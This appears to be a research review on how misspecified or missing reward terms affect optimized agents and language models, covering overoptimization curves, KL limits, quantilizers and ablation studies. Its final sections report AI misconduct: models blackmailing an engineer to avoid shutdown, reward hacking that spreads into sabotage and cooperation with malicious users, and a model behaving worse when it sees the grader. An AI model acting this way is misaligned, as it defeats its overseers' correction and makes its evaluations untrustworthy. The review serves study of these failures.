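In the three-state world from Marklund and colleagues, giving the means state a reward of 1 instead of −1 led to the worst possible policy. Omitting the penalty, so that the reward is 0, loses nothing because the agent still does best by moving on to the end state.

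Marklund and colleagues explain this geometrically, plotting each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The possible shares form a triangle, and the true reward corresponds to a direction. The best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. A wrong reward turns the direction, but the best policy moves to another corner only when the direction passes the perpendicular to one of the sides. Because the agent can't visit the end often, the triangle is very flat and the true direction is already close to the perpendicular, so a small turn is enough to change the best policy.

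*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, varies the size of a similar error. An agent moves around a grid with pits it should avoid, and the experimenter changes the reward for falling into one. When that reward is below 7.774, the best policy still avoids the pits, so leaving out the penalty would not make them worth seeking. At a reward of 20, the best policy is to head for the nearest pit, and the agent learned to do this in all ten training runs.

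At a reward of 5, the trained agent also went for a pit, although this wasn't the best policy even under the faulty reward. The agent had learned a convenient shortcut during training, which the researchers at first mistook for an effect of the wrong reward. An experimenter who looks only at behavior could likewise blame a wrong weight for a loss that better training would have avoided.

Protection against wrong weights may not extend to missing attributes. Liu and colleagues trained one agent to do well under the worst plausible weights for the attributes in its proxy, and another to do well under the worst plausible reward of any form. When the test rewards included attributes missing from the proxy, the first agent's worst-case performance declined, while the second's barely changed. They also varied the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, but only after training, so their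 results can't show how a larger error changes what an agent learns.

### Which objective is the true one?

All of these experiments use a formula as the final measure of value, and people might not agree with it. In the COVID simulation, the larger networks kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Some residents might prefer that policy to the one with the higher true reward. Pan and colleagues say only that early restrictions may have political downsides.

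In the glucose simulation, what counts as a failure depends on which objective is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues use the cost to the patient as the true objective and health risk as the proxy. Their larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the treatment cost more overall, so it counted as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues use health as the true objective and a proxy that prioritizes saving money. Their agent let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range, which also counted as a failure. A patient who cares about both money and health would probably consider the first treatment successful but expensive, and the second a medical emergency.

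## How the loss grows as optimization gets stronger

A flawed objective can look safe when it has only been optimized weakly. In the two-attribute world, optimizing a proxy that left out beauty first raised true value from 4 to 6, then began to lower it. On the collapse view, such falls should get worse as optimizers improve, while on the proportion view, the loss should level off with most of the possible gain intact. Testing these views requires increasing optimization pressure while keeping the error fixed, so experimenters need a way to measure that pressure.

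### How to measure pressure

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, is the easiest method to measure, since a larger n means more pressure. The usual formula for how far this moves the output distribution is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the KL divergence for best-of-n sampling, let u be the probability that a random response scores lower than a given one. Picking the best of n responses multiplies the given response's probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of this factor's logarithm, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the responses picked. Since log u averages −1/n over those responses, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

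In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model grows slowly with n, the number of responses sampled. The standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.4 for ten responses, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is only an upper limit. For example, if a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69, although the formula keeps rising with n.

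Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and each update builds on the last. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same benefit or harm, because KL counts every change from the starting model, useful or not. For example, a model that learned to open each answer with a new greeting would increase its KL without affecting the score much. KL is therefore a reasonable scale for comparing runs of one method but a poor one for comparing different methods.

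Model size is a cruder measure of optimization strength. Pan and colleagues found that some proxies did harm only in networks above a certain size. But when Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, true value peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger model started out better and gained less but didn't exploit the proxy more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

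### The gold reward model experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The experiment measures the loss from errors that arise in training, rather than from a term removed on purpose.

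One of the test prompts was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest. Its proxy score was 0.90, up from 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy scored an answer about potholes highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't measure the gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

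Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a simple curve. Let d be the square root of KL, and set the starting model's gold score to 0. The gold score is then about

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how fast true value rises at first, and β reflects how fast the gain diminishes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

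Under both methods, β declined smoothly as proxies got larger. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

The table shows the best-of-n curve for two hypothetical proxies with illustrative coefficients. Both have α = 0.9. The last column shows what the same sampling would achieve using the true objective, assuming true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

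| Responses sampled | KL | True value, β = 0.3 | True value, β = 0.15 | True value, selecting with the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.63 | 1.17 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.42 | 1.30 | 3.2 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.00 | 1.35 | 4.0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | −0.15 | 1.35 | 4.3 |

Selection with the weaker proxy works best with about 25 responses. By 22,000 the gain is gone, and beyond that the system does worse than a model with no selection. Halving β doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, true value declines more gently after the peak, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL, compared with four times for best-of-n.

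Regret grows from the first row, even while true value is rising, because a stronger search could also have found better responses. The weaker proxy retains about 42% of the possible gain with 10 responses and 13% with 1,000. Before the peak, a developer who tracked only true value would think nothing had gone wrong.

In this experiment, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. The gold score at any given KL was no better than without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Replacing the proxy during training may work better. If training covers the same total distance in k equal stages, each with a reward model trained on fresh judgments, their formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, but it agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's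 argument for replacing a proxy at regular intervals.

### What later experiments changed

Some methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, so there is no proxy score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on a summarization task, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. Even so, quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When the limit on KL was loose, quality peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

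The smallest of the three models, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, held up better. This differs from the result for language models in the earlier experiment, probably because in direct methods the same network produces the answers and judges them, so a larger model is also a better judge. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the new curves well, but so did a quadratic in d. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula, which matters for extrapolating to much stronger optimization.

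Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the reward model learns from M comparisons, these involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the rest, so a system can do no better than choose the best of those 2M. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. A limit of K on the KL divergence similarly caps the gain at √(2K). The possible gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

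A test of the prediction about data used labels from a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely, though a plain logarithm of M fitted nearly as well. On either curve, the peak rises slowly as data increases. By the square-root formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

In their theoretical model, the proxy is the best estimate the data allow, and true value levels off instead of falling as optimization gets stronger. Limited data alone therefore don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. For true value to fall, the reward model must also score some responses higher than the evidence justifies.

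### Why true reward turns around

In small simulated worlds, an experimenter can control the size of the error exactly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) drew two random rewards for each world, treated one as true, and mixed in the other in increasing proportions to make ten proxies. They measured each proxy's error as its angle from the true reward, one of the STARC distances. They varied the optimization pressure by changing how strongly training favored random behavior.

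True reward fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The figure includes very small falls, and many of the proxies were far from the true reward, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of small errors. Falls were less likely at smaller angles.

The explanation is geometric, like the one for the three-state world. With more states and actions, the triangle of possible policies becomes a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then moves it along that face.

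Suppose someone wants to go north but follows a faulty compass that points 60° east of north. At first, every step takes them somewhat north. Then they reach a wall that runs 20° south of east. Following the compass as closely as the wall allows, they slide along it to the east and move south. If the compass were only 15° off, they would slide along the wall in the other direction and keep moving north. With this wall, the compass leads them south only when its error exceeds 20°, the tilt of the wall. Real problems have many walls in many dimensions, and each one the policy meets is another point where true reward can start to fall.

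This picture gives a rule for stopping early if the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Proxy reward rises fastest per unit of distance when training moves straight in the proxy's direction. Training should stop as soon as the next stretch would raise proxy reward at less than sin θ times that maximum rate. When θ is 60°, the threshold is 0.87 times the maximum rate, and sliding along the wall achieves only 0.64 times the maximum, so the walker correctly stops at the wall.

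The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The compass example shows why. With a 15° error, the threshold is 0.26 and sliding earns 0.09, so the walker stops, although going on would have taken them further north. The rule stops them because north could instead lie 15° to the other side of the needle, in which case sliding would do harm. If the developer's estimate of θ is too low, the rule may give no protection.

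### Rare but enormous errors

Limiting KL is meant to keep a model close to familiar outputs, where its reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely. The paper treats the proxy score as true value plus an error, and its results depend on how often the error is extremely large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of stock market losses, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so they are much more common than in a light-tailed distribution such as a bell curve.

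Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 100,000 then have a probability of one in ten billion. If training raises that probability to one in ten thousand, the average proxy score goes up by at least 10, yet the KL is only about 0.0013, because 99.99% of the outputs keep their relative frequencies. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would take a KL of 50. With heavy tails, a model can therefore get a very high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and being no more useful than before.

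The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find one. The damage is also milder than the title suggests, because true value ends up at its starting level rather than below it, so retained value, as the term is used here, is zero. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value instead grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided there is no limit on how good outputs can be.

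Reward models seem to belong to the light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two open reward models, on random text and on ordinary responses, and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for strings that one of the models scored far too highly. If a policy produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence would rise by more than 13.

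This is hard to reconcile with the gold-model experiment. If errors in reward models are light-tailed and independent, true value should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Heavy tails wouldn't fully explain their curves either, since the fitted formulas eventually drop below the starting level. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make a response worse. Length is a plausible example. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers that are overrated and tedious. Kwa and colleagues also don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the openly available models.

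A reward model's errors can do harm when their size depends on quality, even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a model scores very good and very bad essays exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will go mostly to mediocre essays with large positive errors, and harder selection doesn't fix this. Average test error can't reveal this pattern, but comparing the errors on good, middling and bad responses could.

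### When success and harm rise together

Developers can watch for a turning point in true value, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that has none. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images against the instruction. Training with this reward model raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

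Robometer scored successes slightly higher on average (0.64) than wrong-drawer failures (0.61). The average over all attempts was 0.32, because the untrained robot usually achieved very little. Gentle optimization makes an outcome more common whenever it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both did, so both became more common, replacing attempts that achieved very little.

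Whether this counts as a loss depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If it is no worse than any other failure, training helped. If it is as bad as opening the right drawer is good, training made things slightly worse, even though the success rate rose by more than half.

As optimization gets stronger, the highest scores start to matter more than the averages. In one variant of the drawer task, wrong-drawer attempts had the highest scores, so they came to dominate and successes fell in both runs. Even under weaker optimization, wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as training moved the policy away from its starting point. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2% in 120 trials after Robometer training.

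The same reasoning gives developers a test they can run before training. They label a few hundred attempts by the untrained robot, score them, and check whether any harmful outcome scores above the outcomes it would replace. Luo and colleagues applied the test to nine training set-ups, making seven of the predictions in advance, and all nine predictions were correct. In a cube-stacking task, the test identified the only one of three arrangements in which training would make the robot stack the wrong cube. In that arrangement, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. The test can't detect a kind of harm that nobody thought to label.

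### How extreme does optimization have to be?

The fragility thesis is about extreme optimization, but its defenders rarely say how extreme the optimization must be. That depends on how much the learned objective has in common with the intended one. Even weak optimization for paperclips produces a world with little that people want. An assistant with a slightly distorted idea of honesty would probably have to search far beyond ordinary options to do as much damage.

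*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* calls an objective partially catastrophic if increasing optimization power eventually pushes expected true value below some level and keeps it there. The definition doesn't specify when this happens, which could be after a hundred samples or after more computation than anyone will ever have. In the experiments with language models, true value sometimes started to fall early, in one case after a quarter of the training data. But these were declines from a peak, and a summary that is worse than it could have been is a much smaller loss than a worthless future.

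It is also unclear whether very capable systems would optimize to extremes. A system that can achieve 99% of its objective with a small share of the world's resources has little reason to fight for the rest, unlike one whose objective always favors more paperclips. Building systems that follow instructions, as Carlsmith proposes, is another way to avoid an extreme search. However, people with powerful AI will want the best plan it can find, and a less optimized plan sounds worse. It would be worse if the objective were exactly right, but a plan that scores lower on a flawed proxy may well be better.

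In their work on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues argue that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount both prevents disaster and produces valuable outcomes. This fits the experiments, in which true value rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger. The right amount is hard to find because locating the peak requires measuring true value, and its position depends on the reward model, the data and the training method.

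Quantilizers limit optimization without needing to locate the peak. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them for cases where an objective leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, with an objective that doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks ordinary actions, such as those of human traders, by the proxy and picks from the top fraction q.

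A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the ordinary actions, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If one trading plan in a million causes a crash and q is 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000 per plan. This bound also prevents a failure that a KL limit allows. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, training made certain outputs a million times more likely while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence, but a quantilizer with q = 1% could make them at most a hundred times more likely. Similarly, best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as likely.

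Quantilizers have considerable drawbacks. The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary actions, and a one-in-10,000 risk is not small for a system that makes thousands of trades a day. Ordinary actions also have to be reasonably safe when the system takes them for its own purposes, which is doubtful if their side effects spread widely. A quantilizer will almost never find a brilliant plan that no human trader would have tried, so its operators lose much of the benefit they wanted from a powerful system. Making q smaller restores some of that ability but also increases the danger, and sometimes it increases the danger without restoring any ability. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy has independent heavy-tailed errors, selecting only the options above a higher and higher score eventually returns average true value to its level before any selection.

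## Whether a pretrained language model makes up for a missing term

A language model is first trained to predict a vast amount of human text, so it starts from ordinary human behavior, as a quantilizer does. This stage, called pretraining, gives it habits such as staying on topic, stating facts correctly and being polite, to the extent that the text has those qualities. If a later reward leaves out politeness, the model may stay polite anyway. The agents in the traffic and COVID simulations had no such habits, so their losses may be a poor guide to how much value is lost with a language model.

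Grace's comparison with image generators, which rarely leave out noses, supports the same conclusion. But a habit could survive training for several reasons. The reward may not discourage it. Training on some good qualities may strengthen others, because text that is careful in one respect is often careful in others. Or the developer may have kept the model close to its starting point, in which case the habit lasts only while that limit is in place.

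### Removing one reward at a time

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They used 1,000 examples to train T5-large, a small model by today's standards, to answer questions from supplied passages. Crowd workers marked the errors in its answers, and the researchers trained three reward models on those marks. The first checks each clause for irrelevance and repetition, the second checks each sentence against the passages, and the third rates how complete the whole answer is. The combined reward weighted them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. The researchers then removed each reward in turn and trained the language model on the other two.

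| Training reward | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Word overlap with human answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 43.1 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 44.3 | 102 |
| Relevance removed | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 38.5 | 179 |
| Factuality removed | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 43.2 | 78 |
| Completeness removed | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 43.6 | 94 |

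Relevance and factuality both fell below their starting levels when nothing rewarded them. Completeness still rose without a reward, by about 29% of its gain under the full reward. Factuality fell by about 106% of its gain under the full reward. The same percentage isn't useful for relevance, because the full reward had raised it by only 0.2 points.

One question was how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*. The passages give about $2 billion as the total cost of the disaster, including compensation for victims. The model trained on all three rewards correctly described the figure as the total cost. The model trained without the factuality reward answered in one sentence that raising the ship cost about $2 billion, which is false. The model trained without the relevance reward described the salvage at length and gave the $2 billion figure twice.

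The remaining rewards explain much of the difference. A sentence that passes the factuality check earns 0.5. If it consists of two irrelevant clauses, the relevance reward subtracts 0.6, so adding the sentence lowers the total. Without the relevance reward, every such sentence raises the total, and the model learned to copy long stretches of the passages. Its answers averaged 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the limit of 200, which may have kept the loss from growing further. Completeness fared better because copying from the passages to stay factual also adds information.

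The reward models scored these ablations for relevance, factuality and completeness, and their judgments agreed with human labels about 70% to 78% of the time. Human judges compared the full method with other training methods but did not judge the ablations. Because the full run was trained on all three scores, it could have learned to exploit the reward models' mistakes. Part of the apparent loss from removing a reward may therefore reflect less exploitation rather than worse answers.

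Word overlap with human-written answers provides an independent check. By this measure, only removing relevance left the model worse than it started. But word overlap is a poor test of truth, because the false sentence about the *Costa Concordia* uses nearly the same words as the true one.

### Changing a weight by degrees

Wu and colleagues also tried three weights for relevance while keeping the other weights fixed. Cutting the relevance weight by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, lowered the share of relevant clauses by 8.8 percentage points. Removing it lowered the share by 26.7 points, about three times as much. Word overlap fell by 1.2 after the smaller cut and by 5.8 after full removal, nearly five times as much.

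In the smooth case that supports the proportion view, the outcome changes in proportion to the error, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The relevance figures fit the first prediction very well. The second implies that word overlap should have fallen nine times as much, but it fell by less than that, though by more than in proportion to the error. Neither measure suggests a sudden jump, but two cuts are too few to rule out a jump between them, and the complete removal used a different set of test questions.

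Raising the relevance weight too far, to 0.4, did similar harm. The answers got shorter, completeness fell below its starting level, and word overlap fell by 0.9.

The right weight can also depend on how long training lasts. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same purpose as that reply, such as asking a question. They trained the model on each reward alone, with no KL penalty, and judged quality by the average of several other text measures. In both cases quality rose at first and then fell, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that the missing reward wasn't needed.

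The best level at which to stop increasing each reward changed when both rewards were used together. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights during training so that each reward reached a target level and stayed there. This method performed better than fixed weights and held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets set 10% too high or too low gave worse results. This study had no human judges either.

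### Missing terms in agent rewards

More recent ablations concern agents that operate websites and phones. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check an agent's clicks before they happen, so that the agent avoids fake download buttons and misleading pop-ups. The reward penalizes approving a deceptive click ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one. When they removed these severity weights, the rate of wrongly approved deceptive clicks, which they call fatal errors, rose from 9.75% to 27.53%.

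This is closer to a mis-weighting than an omission. The reward still penalizes a fatal error, but apparently only as much as any other mistake, a cut of about 90%. The share of clicks judged correctly fell only from 55.9% to 51.4%, so anyone who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

A further result makes the comparison hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the reward to the model's confidence, removing the severity weights and two other adjustments, the fatal-error rate was only 12.37%. Removing the severity weights alone did far more harm than removing all three. One of the other adjustments changes penalties according to the size and position of areas on the screen, and it may have distorted the reward once the severity weights were gone. The difference could also be due to chance, since each version has only one reported figure. Errors were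 measured on a set of labeled screenshots. Without a fatal-error rate for the untrained model, we can't tell whether the weakened reward made the model worse or only improved it less.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studies phone agents that earn a reward for finishing a task and partial credit for milestones, such as opening a search box. The training formula has no KL penalty. Without the milestones, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 32.8% to 39.7% on the tasks it trained on, but fell from 57.6% to 51.1% on a second set. With the milestones, it improved on both. A 3-billion-parameter model improved on both sets even without milestones.

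Users don't value the milestones for themselves, though. The reward for finishing already describes what people want, and the milestones only make it easier to learn. The drop is therefore more like the slow learning that an accurate but uninformative reward model can cause than like the effect of a missing concern. On hard tasks, success fell from 14.3% to 9.5% without the milestones and rose to 19.0% with them. Those percentages match 3, 2 and 4 successes out of 21 tasks, so each difference may be only one or two tasks.

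*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on a few processors, reports a clearer case of concerns missing from the reward. A search agent trained only on the accuracy of its answers collapsed, while one trained with several rewards did not. Without rewards for good behavior, the agent also made far too many calls to its search tool. Any restraint it had learned in pretraining was evidently too weak to last.

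### Why ablation tables are weak evidence

Researchers usually include an ablation table to show that each part of a new method helps. If removing a part makes no difference, they have good reason to drop it before publication, and the harmless omission never appears in print. The omissions that do appear therefore tend to be the harmful ones, which favors the collapse view. Verma complains more broadly that the published record consists of the small fraction of runs that worked.

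The tables also tend to compare only full weight with zero weight. The question-answering experiment is a rare exception, in which Wu and colleagues tried three relevance weights to show that users could customize the model. Comparing only full and zero weight gives the two ends of a loss curve but not its shape, because a proportional loss, a quadratic loss and a sudden jump could all have the same ends.

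Removing a reward can also change how strongly training optimizes the remaining ones. In the question-answering experiment, the three weights add up to 1.1, or 0.6 without factuality. The KL penalty stays the same, so it has more influence when factuality is removed, and the settings that suit the full reward may not suit the reduced one. A fair comparison would retune each version or match the runs by how far they moved from the starting model.

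Scoring an ablation with a separate judge is less circular than scoring it with the same reward models that trained it. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), for example, builds a reward from visible features such as length, repetition and relevance, and checks it against a separate gold reward model. Small tests can also be unreliable. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500.

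### What a KL penalty can hide

If a quality missing from the learned objective survives training with a KL penalty, pretraining may have made it robust, or the optimization may have been too weak to degrade it.

Suppose the reward includes attribute A but omits B, and training maximizes A minus β times the KL divergence. The best model then multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(A/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When β is large, the average level of B changes by approximately

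Cov(A, B)/β,

where Cov(A, B) is the covariance of the two attributes across the starting model's responses. If they are unrelated, B stays where it was. If they conflict, B falls, but a strong penalty keeps the fall small.

When both attributes follow bell curves, B changes by exactly ρ√(2K) standard deviations, where ρ is their correlation and K is the KL divergence that training reaches. For the same pretrained model and a mild conflict of ρ = −0.3, B falls by 0.3 standard deviations at a KL of 0.5, which a small test could easily miss. It falls by 1.2 at a KL of 8 and by 3 at a KL of 50.

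The penalty also works like an extra term in the reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the starting model's probability for the response, plus a bonus for variety. In this sense, pretraining does make up for a missing term, because the extra term stands in for every concern that the reward leaves out. If the starting model rarely writes insults, insults are penalized even when the reward doesn't account for them. But the size of this penalty depends on how unlikely the response was under the starting model, not on how bad it is, and it shrinks if the developer lowers β.

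*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model among the ways to keep a proxy reward in line with true quality. This is sensible advice for developers, but training under a strong penalty is a poor test of the fragility thesis. To find out whether pretraining protects a concern that the reward omits, an experimenter would have to weaken the penalty step by step and check whether the model's behavior still reflects that concern as the remaining rewards keep rising.

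The confound casts more doubt on results that show no harm than on results that show harm. Wu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.3, the highest of the three they tried, and relevance and factuality still fell below their starting levels. Weak optimization can't explain those declines, and stronger optimization might have made them worse. The rise in completeness is less reassuring because it could disappear under a weaker penalty.

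### What fills a gap in safety training

Developers now grade many answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that describes how they should act and why. A modern version of the question-answering experiment would drop one criterion or principle and train heavily on the rest, but there are few published results of this kind.

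The closest evidence about a constitution comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. One possibility was that training after pretraining had accidentally rewarded such behavior. The paper's main explanation is that safety training hadn't covered the situation, since almost all of it consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the scenario the model worked as an agent with access to email. On this explanation, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

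Several results support this. Misaligned actions were more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs made such actions less common, even though the stories didn't involve blackmail. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution along with such stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This is evidence against the idea that pretraining fills gaps safely. The text that the model learned from surely contained many objections to blackmail, but it also contained stories in which an AI does whatever it takes to survive. A pretrained model can have learned a lot about a human concern and still act on something else in a situation that training doesn't cover. How it acts then depends on which part of the text the situation resembles.

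Kutasov and colleagues also tested ways to fill the gap deliberately, measuring the average rate of misaligned actions across three scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma, reduced it to about 1%.

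As the last step in making those advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, close to the 22% before training. Most of the benefit therefore came from the constitution's content, not from practice at giving advice. But nobody tested whether the other principles would make up for removing one, such as honesty.

Training on the advice examples also improved results on broader audits, unlike training on near-copies of the test scenarios. This supports the more hopeful idea that training on some good conduct strengthens the rest. However, most of these experiments trained the model to imitate good answers, not to search for high-scoring ones. The gains lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behavior, so it put little pressure on the model to lose them. Kutasov and colleagues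 don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a study of AI agents that design fixes for such problems, also did not test whether its improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### How far a narrow error spreads

An ablation is easiest to interpret if a wrong reward affects only the quality it concerns. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others, a result they called emergent misalignment. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, they trained a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicine, recommended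 theft to make money and named Hitler as its favorite historical figure. In a follow-up, a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds also expressed 19th-century views about women.

Judged as an ablation, the loss here is far larger than the error. The training examples were wrong about one narrow kind of work, but the damage reached attributes they never mentioned. Pretraining made this worse because it had linked writing harmful code to the kind of character who does other harmful things. Yudkowsky and others saw reason for hope in this, since the effects of a few good examples might spread just as widely.

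However, training on insecure code is more like giving a term the wrong sign than leaving it out. The training examples taught the model to do harm, whereas a reward that ignores security would score safe and unsafe code equally. With a missing term, this kind of spread should begin only once training reaches behavior that earns more reward by neglecting the missing concern. A short or weak training run might never reach that point.

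Reinforcement learning with a flawed reward can change a pretrained model's behavior beyond the training task. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi describes an Anthropic experiment that gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real ones. As soon as the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but didn't develop the other behaviors. Betley and colleagues had similarly found that training a model on insecure code didn't cause wider harmful behavior if the user in the training examples wanted the code for a computer security class.

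A later experiment found much less spread. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the regular model elsewhere. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. However, when the researchers told it that a task would be graded and put the grader in plain view, it would do things that it otherwise refused to do.

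These results are compatible because the same kind of error can stay confined or spread, depending on what the surrounding text implies about it. The size of the error in the reward therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss. This favors the view that the answer depends on how the error is measured. A useful measure would have to account for what the model learned to associate with the error, which comparing two reward formulas wouldn't reveal.

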